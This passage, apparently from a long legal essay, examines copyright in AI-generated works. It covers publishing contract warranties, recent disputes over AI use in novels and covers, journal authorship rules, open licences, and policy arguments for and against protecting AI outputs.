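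An explicit clause avoids most of this argument. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* includes one that requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text and limits it to either "a de minimis" amount or 5 per cent, as the parties choose. Five per cent of a 90,000-word novel is 4,500 words, or about a chapter, so a publisher that agreed to the higher limit could be accepting a chapter with no American copyright. The clause also does not specify how to count a sentence that the author wrote and a model reworded.

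### Two novels that publishers lost

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette, one of the largest trade publishers, brought it out in Britain that November. In March 2026, The New York Times approached Hachette with evidence that the book appeared to be AI-generated. Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, a test by the founder of the AI-detection company Pangram suggested that AI had generated 78 per cent of the text.

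Ballard denies using AI and told the newspaper that someone she had hired to edit the book had used it. An author in that position could still be in breach of contract, because a warranty of originality usually covers the book's contents, whoever put them there. Hachette said it requires original submissions and asks authors to disclose any use of AI in the writing process, according to The Washington Times (2026).

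The issue in the second case was proof of how the manuscript was written. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, sold his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* to Minotaur, part of Macmillan, after an auction involving 14 publishers. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations of AI use* (2026) reports that the deal was worth over $2 million. In July 2026, an editor raised concerns about AI, and Falade's agents withdrew the book. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that the agents told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

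Falade says he used AI only for research, which would not affect the copyright in sentences he wrote himself. His agents did not say that a model had written the book. Plagiarism Today points out that the agents gave up a commission probably worth at least $300,000, so they presumably had serious doubts, but those doubts may have been wrong. Falade also argued that publishers were too ready to suspect successful Black authors and that AI detectors often produce false positives.

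The agents also stopped offering the film rights. Film Stories' *The book deal* attributes the collapse to practical concerns about copyright and compares the risk to what happened to *Night of the Living Dead*. That film's distributor released it in 1968 without the copyright notice that American law then required, so other companies could sell copies without permission. A studio that spends millions adapting a novel would own the copyright in its film, but if the novel had no copyright, anyone could film the same story.

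BTO advises authors to save their drafts and their conversations with AI tools, and publishers to raise any suspicions privately. An author might be able to sue for defamation if a publisher wrongly accuses them in public.

### The warranty of non-infringement

Authors also warrant that a book does not infringe anyone else's copyright. This is harder to promise about AI-generated material, because the author cannot know everything the developer trained the model on.

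An output can infringe copyright even if nobody owns the copyright in the output itself. Suppose the fox in the student's fourth picture closely resembles a fox from a well-known illustrator's books. The student owns no American copyright in the picture, but the illustrator can still sue both the student and the publisher. In the United States and Britain, a publisher that prints an infringing picture is liable even if it did not know that the picture copied another one.

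The illustrator would have to prove actual copying and substantial similarity, the two elements described in Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. In that case, a federal court in New York let authors proceed with claims that ChatGPT's outputs, including summaries of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, infringed their books. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), the court compared protected elements, such as characters, plot and setting, and left out stock characters and abstract ideas. The court did not decide that the summaries infringed, but a publisher planning AI-written study guides should take the ruling seriously.

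AI also weakens a common defence to a claim of copying, that the novelist has never read the other book. If a model wrote the disputed passage, the passage could still have come from that book, because the developer may have trained the model on it. No court is known to have decided whether such training is enough to prove that the novelist copied the book.

Hachette hired the artist Robert Santora to make covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown and later gave the books new covers. Santora sued in June 2025 (Weld, 2025, *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*). Hachette replied that its own designers had made the new covers. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown that the new covers were substantially similar to his art (Law360, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*).

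Press coverage focused on AI, but Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) found only one mention of it in the original complaint, which alleged that Hachette had used "techniques such as artificial intelligence". Whether Hachette had used AI made no difference to the comparison, because a close copy can infringe and a sufficiently different cover does not, whether a person paints it by hand or a model generates it.

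### Losing copyright in the human parts

An author who includes infringing material can also lose the copyright in their own contribution. Section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act does not protect any part of a work that unlawfully uses copyrighted material. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer had used Sylvester Stallone's characters without permission in an outline for a fourth *Rocky* film. A trial court in California held that no part of the outline had copyright, including what the writer had invented.

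The congressional report on the 1976 Act explains that, under this rule, an unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright because it uses the novel throughout. But if an anthology contains one poem that the editor had no right to print, the rest is still protected. If the fox that the student painted over in the twelfth picture unlawfully copied the illustrator's character, the student could therefore lose the copyright in the painting but not in the story.

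The rule concerns material that appears in the work. An output that contained nothing protected from the training material would probably be unaffected even if a court found that the developer had trained its model unlawfully, though no court is known to have ruled on this. British law is less severe. In *Redwood Music v Chappell*, the High Court held that an unauthorised arrangement of a song could have its own copyright even though it infringed the song's copyright.

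### The indemnity and the duty to register

An indemnity obliges the author to cover the publisher's losses and legal costs if a warranty proves false. It works reasonably well when an illustrator sues the publisher for copying a picture, but less well when the text has no copyright. The publisher's problem is then a rival selling the same text, against whom it has no claim, rather than a lawsuit.

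Some indemnities cover only third-party claims. For other losses, the publisher would have to sue the author for breach of warranty, or cancel the contract and demand the advance back. All these remedies depend on whether the author can pay. Some AI companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over outputs, but an author with a consumer account usually has no such protection.

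American publishing contracts often require the publisher to register the copyright. The publisher cannot complete the application accurately unless the author has disclosed any AI-generated text that it must exclude. The Authors Guild's *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers* warns that knowingly failing to disclose this text in the application can be fraud on the Copyright Office.

If the author hides the AI-generated text from the publisher, the person who signs the registration application may honestly believe it is accurate. The registration might then remain valid under *Unicolors*, which excuses honest mistakes. But a court could also consider what the author knew, particularly if the form names the author as the copyright owner.

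### Translations, audiobooks and covers

Publishers can add AI-generated material to a book themselves. The A.V. Club's *Read This* describes a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously that large publishers were forcing AI tools into their work and that the results included invented quotations. If a publisher's editor has a model rewrite several chapters, the publisher may reduce the copyright it paid for. The Authors Guild offers a clause that bars publishers from using AI for substantial edits, and others that require the author's consent to AI translation, narration and artwork.

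AI translation carries little copyright risk while the original novel is still protected, but much more once the novel is out of copyright. If an American publisher has a model translate a Zola novel and prints the result unchanged, a rival can reprint the translation the next day. A human translation would have had its own copyright, which the publisher could license. The Guild's clause lets human translators use AI, provided that the translation "substantially comprises human creation" and the translator reviews and approves every word.

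Similarly, an audiobook's AI narration may have no copyright in the United States, but selling unauthorized copies still infringes the copyright in the book. Britain would also protect the recording.

A cover is easier to separate from the text. As Ilona explains in *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover* (2026), the fantasy writers who publish as Ilona Andrews had a contract that banned AI, and their publisher, Tor, had a similar clause in its contracts with artists. The cover artist used generative AI without telling Tor or the writers. After two other artists noticed and commented on Instagram, Tor withdrew the cover in November 2026 and apologised.

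Tor had seen a sketch beforehand, which the authors said looked typical for a cover. They may now ask artists for their project files. Tor can probably claim against the artist for breach of contract, but the clauses did not help it detect the AI. Nor would they have given it copyright in the AI-generated parts of the cover, because the artist could not assign a copyright that did not exist.

### What authors have to disclose

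Several trade schemes ask authors about AI, but they set different thresholds. Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations. Cader reported this rule in September 2023 in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets out the conditions for a mark that authors can print on their books. The Society of Authors runs a British version, which the law firm Wiggin has described.

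| Scheme | What the author has to do | AI use that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild model clause | Disclose all AI-generated text to the publisher | Text up to the agreed limit |
| Human Authored mark, United States | Sign a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text | Spelling and grammar checks, an index, and very general brainstorming |
| Human Authored mark, Britain | Sign a declaration that no generative model produced the work | Spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming and research |
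| Amazon KDP | Tell Amazon about AI-generated content | "AI-assisted" work, which authors need not disclose |

Amazon KDP counts text as AI-generated if a model created it, even if the author later edited it heavily. A novelist who has a model draft a chapter and then rewrites every sentence must therefore tell Amazon that the chapter is AI-generated, but may well own copyright in the rewritten version.

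The Human Authored mark does not prove copyright either. The Authors Guild does not check books before issuing it, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text. An author who lies breaks the licence agreement and may infringe the Guild's trade mark. The Guild answers critics of this honour system by pointing out that publishers do not independently verify authors' warranties before signing contracts. The comparison is fair, although Falade's agents decided his assurances were not enough.

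UCL Press, in its *AI policy for book authors*, asks authors to disclose their use of generative AI both when they propose a book and when they submit it. Disclosure at the proposal stage lets the press decide what it is willing to buy before the book is written. The Society of Authors issued guidance in 2023 that covers publishers' use of AI as well as authors', according to The Bookseller's *SoA urges vigilance in new AI guidance for authors*.

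### Why journals do not accept AI authors

Several research papers had named ChatGPT as an author by January 2023. One appeared in a nursing education journal, which later removed ChatGPT as an author. *Nature* and *Science* announced in January 2023 that they would not accept AI authors. *Science* also banned AI-generated text, but began to allow it with disclosure that November.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, adopted the same position on authorship in February 2023. It reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright agreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) followed in May. Its recommendations require each author to do four things:

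- contribute substantially to the research
- draft the paper or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the work

A model might produce a draft, but nobody can question it about suspicious data or hold it to account if the data are false.

This reason differs from the one in copyright law, where authorship depends on who created the expression. A professional medical writer who drafts a whole paper may be its author in copyright law, but that work alone would not qualify the writer for authorship under the ICMJE's criteria. A scientist who designed the study and critically reviewed the draft can be listed as an author without having written any of it.

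The journals' objection would therefore remain even if Congress gave copyright to AI-generated text. A British researcher who was the legal author of a model's text under section 9(3) would still have to take responsibility for it in the journal and, in most cases, disclose that a model had produced it.

### Publishing under a CC BY licence

Many open-access journals publish articles under CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit the author, link to the licence and indicate any changes. These conditions do not apply to parts of an article that have no copyright. If an author generated one diagram in an article from a short prompt, an American textbook publisher could reprint that diagram without crediting anyone, but it would have to follow the licence if it also reprinted the surrounding text.

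A CC BY journal loses much less than a trade publisher when nobody owns the AI-generated material, because it has already given everyone permission to reprint the article. The loss can be greater under a licence that forbids commercial use. Some journals that use these licences sell reprints to drug companies, which would not need permission to reproduce an AI-generated diagram that nobody owned.

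A CC BY label also does not protect people who reuse an infringing diagram. If an AI-generated diagram reproduces one from somebody else's textbook, the journal had no right to license that material. The owner of the original could sue a teacher who relied on the label and printed the copy in a course pack, and the standard licence gives the teacher no warranty that the journal held the necessary rights.

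## Should the law protect work that no human authored?

The law probably should not protect work that costs almost nothing to make, which includes most AI-generated pictures and text. The case for protection is better for work that is expensive to produce and easy to copy, such as some software, but there is little evidence that people need copyright to produce it. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office considered the arguments for new rights and recommended no change to the law. Abbott and Rothman (2025) argue in *When machines create* that refusing protection to AI-generated works contradicts the public interest purpose of American copyright. Ryan Abbott is Stephen Thaler's lawyer.

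Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), call an output "authorless" if neither the developer nor the user did enough to be its author and the two did not work on it together. They point out that the common arguments for authors' rights, that a work comes from its author's labour or expresses their personality, cannot apply if there is no author. Supporters of protection therefore have to show that it would benefit the public.

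### Would copyright lead people to make more?

Goold (2025), in *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works*, describes the trade-off in copyright. Charging for a picture excludes some people who could have enjoyed it without depriving anyone else of it. Copyright law allows this loss because some works are expensive to create. The film *Wicked* cost $145 million, and its studio would probably not have made it without a way to recover the money.

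Abbott and Rothman argue that copyright in outputs would encourage people to use AI to make and distribute valuable works, and companies to develop better models. On the first point, Goold replies that he has never painted anything but has made hundreds of images with Midjourney. If a picture takes a minute to make, its maker has little investment to recover. OpenAI's users make more than 3 billion pictures a week, even though those who only write prompts probably get no copyright in the United States. This suggests that most of them do not need copyright as an incentive.

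Goold answers the second point by arguing that patents already reward new technology. The law does not give typewriter makers copyright in novels to encourage better typewriters. The AI company Hugging Face told the Copyright Office that "very little to no innovation" in generative AI comes from the hope of owning outputs. Developers can also rely on trade secrets and copyright in their own software.

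These replies are convincing for a picture of a fox but less so for a computer program that an AI agent wrote and a company spent months testing. Ginsburg and Budiardjo make a similar distinction. Computer-generated music fitted to the scenes of one film is of little use to anyone else, so its maker may not need protection. But a computer-generated news report is valuable for its content, and a rival could republish it immediately, despite patents on the model and contracts with customers. They accept that only something like copyright would stop the rival, but they think it "imprudent (and premature)" to design a new right without empirical evidence.

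Copyright might also encourage companies to publish outputs they would otherwise keep secret, though this effect is probably small. A picture book earns nothing until somebody publishes it, and software companies often keep their source code secret even when they own the copyright.

### Choosing an owner

The law could assign ownership even without a human author, and in 1986 the law professor Pamela Samuelson argued that the owner should be the user. In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works*, she accepted that a user might contribute too little to be an author in the ordinary sense, but favoured the user as "the person who most immediately caused the work to be brought into being". The programmer already earns money from the program, while the user has the output and decides whether to publish it. Her column in Communications of the ACM describes AI authorship in the mid-1980s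 as a "toy problem", because software had not yet produced anything commercially significant.

Abbott and Rothman would instead give the rights to the owner of the AI system. This makes no difference to Thaler, who both owned and used his machine. But OpenAI would get the first claim to billions of ChatGPT pictures a week. Its current terms would pass that claim to users, but another company could keep it. Giving the rights to the user, as Samuelson proposes, fits the incentive argument better, because OpenAI does not decide whether a particular picture is worth making.

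Ginsburg and Budiardjo object that treating the user as the author leads to odd results. When someone asks a poet for a poem about the moon in iambic pentameter, the poet is the author, but if the same person typed the same words into a model, that person would be the author despite contributing nothing more. This is a good reason not to call the user an author under existing law. A legislature could still give rights to someone who is not an author in the ordinary sense, as the British Parliament did in 1988 for whoever makes the arrangements necessary to create the work.

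The fact that someone could own an output also doesn't mean that anyone should. In 2023, Samuelson and several colleagues opposed a special right for AI-generated material and told the U.S. Copyright Office that "AIs do the work they are programmed to do, without regard to incentives". That is true, but Abbott agrees that machines need no incentive. He is concerned with the people who build and use them, and the better reply to him is that those people already seem to have enough incentive.

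### Hiding the use of AI

Denying copyright to AI-generated work gives people a reason to lie about how they made it. The law professor Jacob Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that such deception harms audiences, many of whom care whether a person made a work. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* adds that uncertainty about the rules may lead some creators to hide their use of AI and others to avoid it.

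This is one of the better arguments for protection, but copyright is only part of the reason people hide their use of AI. In June 2023, the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the visuals in the opening credits. Viewers and artists objected, and Marvel then described AI as just one of its artists' tools. Noti-Victor also cites a 2023 study by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, in which people rated AI-made paintings more highly when they were randomly labelled "human-created" rather than "AI-created". Someone selling AI pictures would still gain by lying, even if the pictures had copyright.

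Weaker protection for AI-generated pictures would still give users a legal reason to lie about who made them. In Britain, computer-generated works get a shorter copyright term than ordinary ones and no moral rights, so a user does better by claiming to have drawn the picture. Congress could remove that reason completely only by giving AI-generated pictures the same rights as those made by people, the option that would burden everyone else the most.

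### Crowding out human authors

The U.S. Copyright Office fears that a large volume of AI-generated material will crowd out human work and leave authors unable to make a living. Universal Music Group told the Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. The Authors Guild warned that equal copyright protection for AI-generated works would leave writers and other "creative middle class professions" unable to compete.

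AI content floods the market because it is cheap, however, and it can be even cheaper to use without copyright. One commenter predicted that American artists would be "swept away by a public domain flood" of foreign AI content if the United States refused to protect outputs. The Copyright Office does not fully answer this prediction, and its report is more persuasive about the harm AI does to artists than about how much copyright in AI outputs would add to that harm.

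Protecting work that no human authored could leave human creators worse off in at least two ways. A publisher that wants exclusive illustrations now has a reason to hire an illustrator, because an American publisher cannot get exclusive rights in a picture generated from a prompt. If Congress protected such pictures, the illustrator would lose that advantage. In music, American streaming services pay some songwriting royalties into a shared pool under a blanket licence. The US Copyright Office has said that songs without human authorship do not qualify for the licence. If those songs had copyright, their owners could claim part of the money that now goes to human songwriters.

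New rights could also restrict later artists. If nobody owns an AI picture of a fox, an artist can copy it, repaint it and own the repainting. Under new rights, even an artist who independently draws a similar fox may have to persuade a court that they never saw the AI picture. Such disputes become more likely when one company's users are adding billions of pictures a week. A brief by Schlafly (2025) in Thaler's Supreme Court case argued that copyright's penalties could deter speech. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 for one wilfully infringed work.

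### Foreign competition, disability and certainty

Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that creative businesses would move to countries with more generous rules. This seems unlikely, because copyright depends mainly on where the copying happens. An American company can already claim British rights in Britain without moving there, and moving would not give it American rights. The Office replied that protection did not yet differ much between countries.

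Others argued that protection would help people with disabilities to create. Their examples mostly involved AI as an aid to a person's own expression, which American copyright already covers. The country singer Randy Travis has had limited speech since a stroke. For a song released in 2024, the singer James Dupré recorded the vocals, and Travis's team converted them to Travis's voice with an AI model built from his earlier recordings. The Office registered the recording because the phrasing and other musical choices came from people.

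Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub argued that uncertainty reduces the commercial value of work made with AI. The Office answered that legislation could not make the rules much clearer, since each case depends on how the work was made. That is true only if Congress keeps the human authorship requirement, because a law that gave users the copyright in every output would make ownership much clearer. But Britain's experience suggests that naming an author in a statute is not enough, because lawyers there still disagree about whether works without a human author can be original.

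### Evidence from countries with and without protection

Countries that protect computer-generated works do not clearly attract more investment in AI. The British government has noted that the United States and China have no equivalent rule, yet attract more investment than Britain does. But investors also care about access to capital, computing power and skilled staff, so the comparison is weak evidence of copyright's effect. In 2022, Britain's Intellectual Property Office found it "unclear" whether removing the protection would help or harm innovation.

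A before-and-after comparison isn't possible yet because Britain adopted section 9(3) in 1988, long before generative AI. Repealing it would allow one, but only if somebody first measured how much businesses rely on it.

Of the ten common-law countries, those without a rule have had slightly more court disputes over who owns AI outputs. The United States has had Thaler's and Allen's lawsuits, and Canada has the challenge to *SURYAST*. Among the countries with a rule, India has Thaler's appeal, and Britain has had only the 2006 pool game case, which did not involve AI. The rule probably does not explain this difference, because all four AI cases began with an application to a copyright register, and Britain has no register. Disputes can also arise without an application, as the infringement case over a prompted image in Beijing did.

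*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes economic theory on generative AI and intellectual property as still limited. It discusses a 2025 model by Yang and Zhang in which the copyright status of AI outputs and the rules on training data together affect how much new work people create and how much companies invest in AI. Yang and Zhang find that stronger copyright in outputs could slow AI development and leave society worse off. This finding depends on the model's assumptions, and researchers would still have to test it against real markets.

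Surveys of opinion do not supply the missing evidence. The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments. About half addressed whether AI outputs should have copyright, and the vast majority of those commenters thought existing law adequate. Gupta and Ilin (2025), in *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI and Copyright*, found that the general public's comments were strongly negative about AI's role in creative work, while experts' views were more nuanced. The commenters chose to take part, so they may not represent anyone else, and their opinions cannot show whether copyright would change how much people create. Bellaiche's experiment is similarly limited because it tested how much people liked a painting, not who they thought should own it.

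The evidence is therefore too thin to settle the debate. Still, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want new rights, because an exclusive right restricts other people immediately, while its benefits are uncertain.

### Four possible policies

The table shows how four policies would affect the student's eleven untouched pictures in the United States if the student typed a short prompt for each.

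| Policy | How it would work | Some supporters | The eleven pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short special right | A few years' protection against copying, separate from copyright | ImageRights, Rightsify, Jani McCutcheon | Protected for a few years |
| Protection tied to disclosure | The owner gets rights but has to state what AI made | Abbott and Rothman, in part | Protected if the student is open about the model |
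| A lower threshold for authorship | Prompting, or at least detailed prompting, makes the user an author | Robert Denicola, Edward Lee | Protected only under the broadest version |
| No change | Copyright covers only what a person contributed | U.S. Copyright Office, Goold | No copyright |

Supporters of a special right say lawmakers could decide how long it lasts and who owns it to suit AI. For example, it could last two years instead of the author's lifetime plus seventy years. At OpenAI's current rate, a two-year right would still cover about 300 billion pictures from that company's tools at any one time. The United States has created special rights before, for the layouts of computer chips in 1984 and the designs of boat hulls in 1998. A technology trade association told the U.S. Copyright Office that the chip law quickly became obsolete, and most commenters who discussed special rights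 opposed them.

Europe's database right, which rewards investment rather than creativity, is a closer precedent. The European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, nine years after its adoption, and could not show that it had increased database production. A narrower proposal, which Ginsburg and Budiardjo attribute to Ana Ramalho, would leave outputs in the public domain but give a limited right to whoever first publishes them. This would reward distribution, although posting a picture online now costs almost nothing.

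Abbott and Rothman want the law to recognise AI as a "functional" author, which would make the record more accurate while giving the rights to the system's owner. A full disclosure scheme would go further and make protection depend on disclosure. The Berne Convention forbids its members from making foreign authors' copyright depend on such formalities, so the scheme would fit more easily with a special right. The scheme would also have to define what people must disclose. *Stay Original* (Sng, 2025) criticises the existing American disclosure duty for covering works in which AI only put the author's expression into fixed form, while missing some in which AI supplied the main creative inspiration.

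Noti-Victor would encourage disclosure without protecting the outputs. Under an existing American doctrine, copyright misuse, courts can refuse to enforce a copyright if its owner claims rights over public-domain material. A novelist who secretly included an AI-written chapter and claimed to own it might then be unable to enforce copyright in the chapters they wrote themselves. That risk would strongly deter concealment, but the penalty is perhaps too harsh for someone who misunderstood the rules. Somebody would also still have to discover the AI chapter.

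The threshold for authorship could be lowered in several ways. Denicola would treat anyone who starts the generation as the author, because he thinks it is pointless to distinguish AI as a tool from AI as a creator. Lee would require creative choices, so a person who planned and revised a picture would qualify, but someone who typed one line might not. Lee's version carries much less risk of crowding out human authors, since it rewards work that a person did. Courts could adopt it without new legislation, and Allen's case gives one court the chance to do so.

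Most of those who prefer no change would still protect a person's edits to an output. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that copyright in those edits is enough to encourage people to polish raw output. It also argues that copyright in the outputs themselves would not help the artists whose work trained the models, because users would hold the rights and would not have to pay the artists. In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă also concludes that the works should stay in the public domain for now, although he thinks that if anyone is entitled to the copyright under American law, it is the AI itself.

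Most European Union governments told the EU's Council in 2024 that AI outputs needed no new protection. But India and Hong Kong already have a rule that names an author, so leaving the law unchanged there would keep that rule in place.
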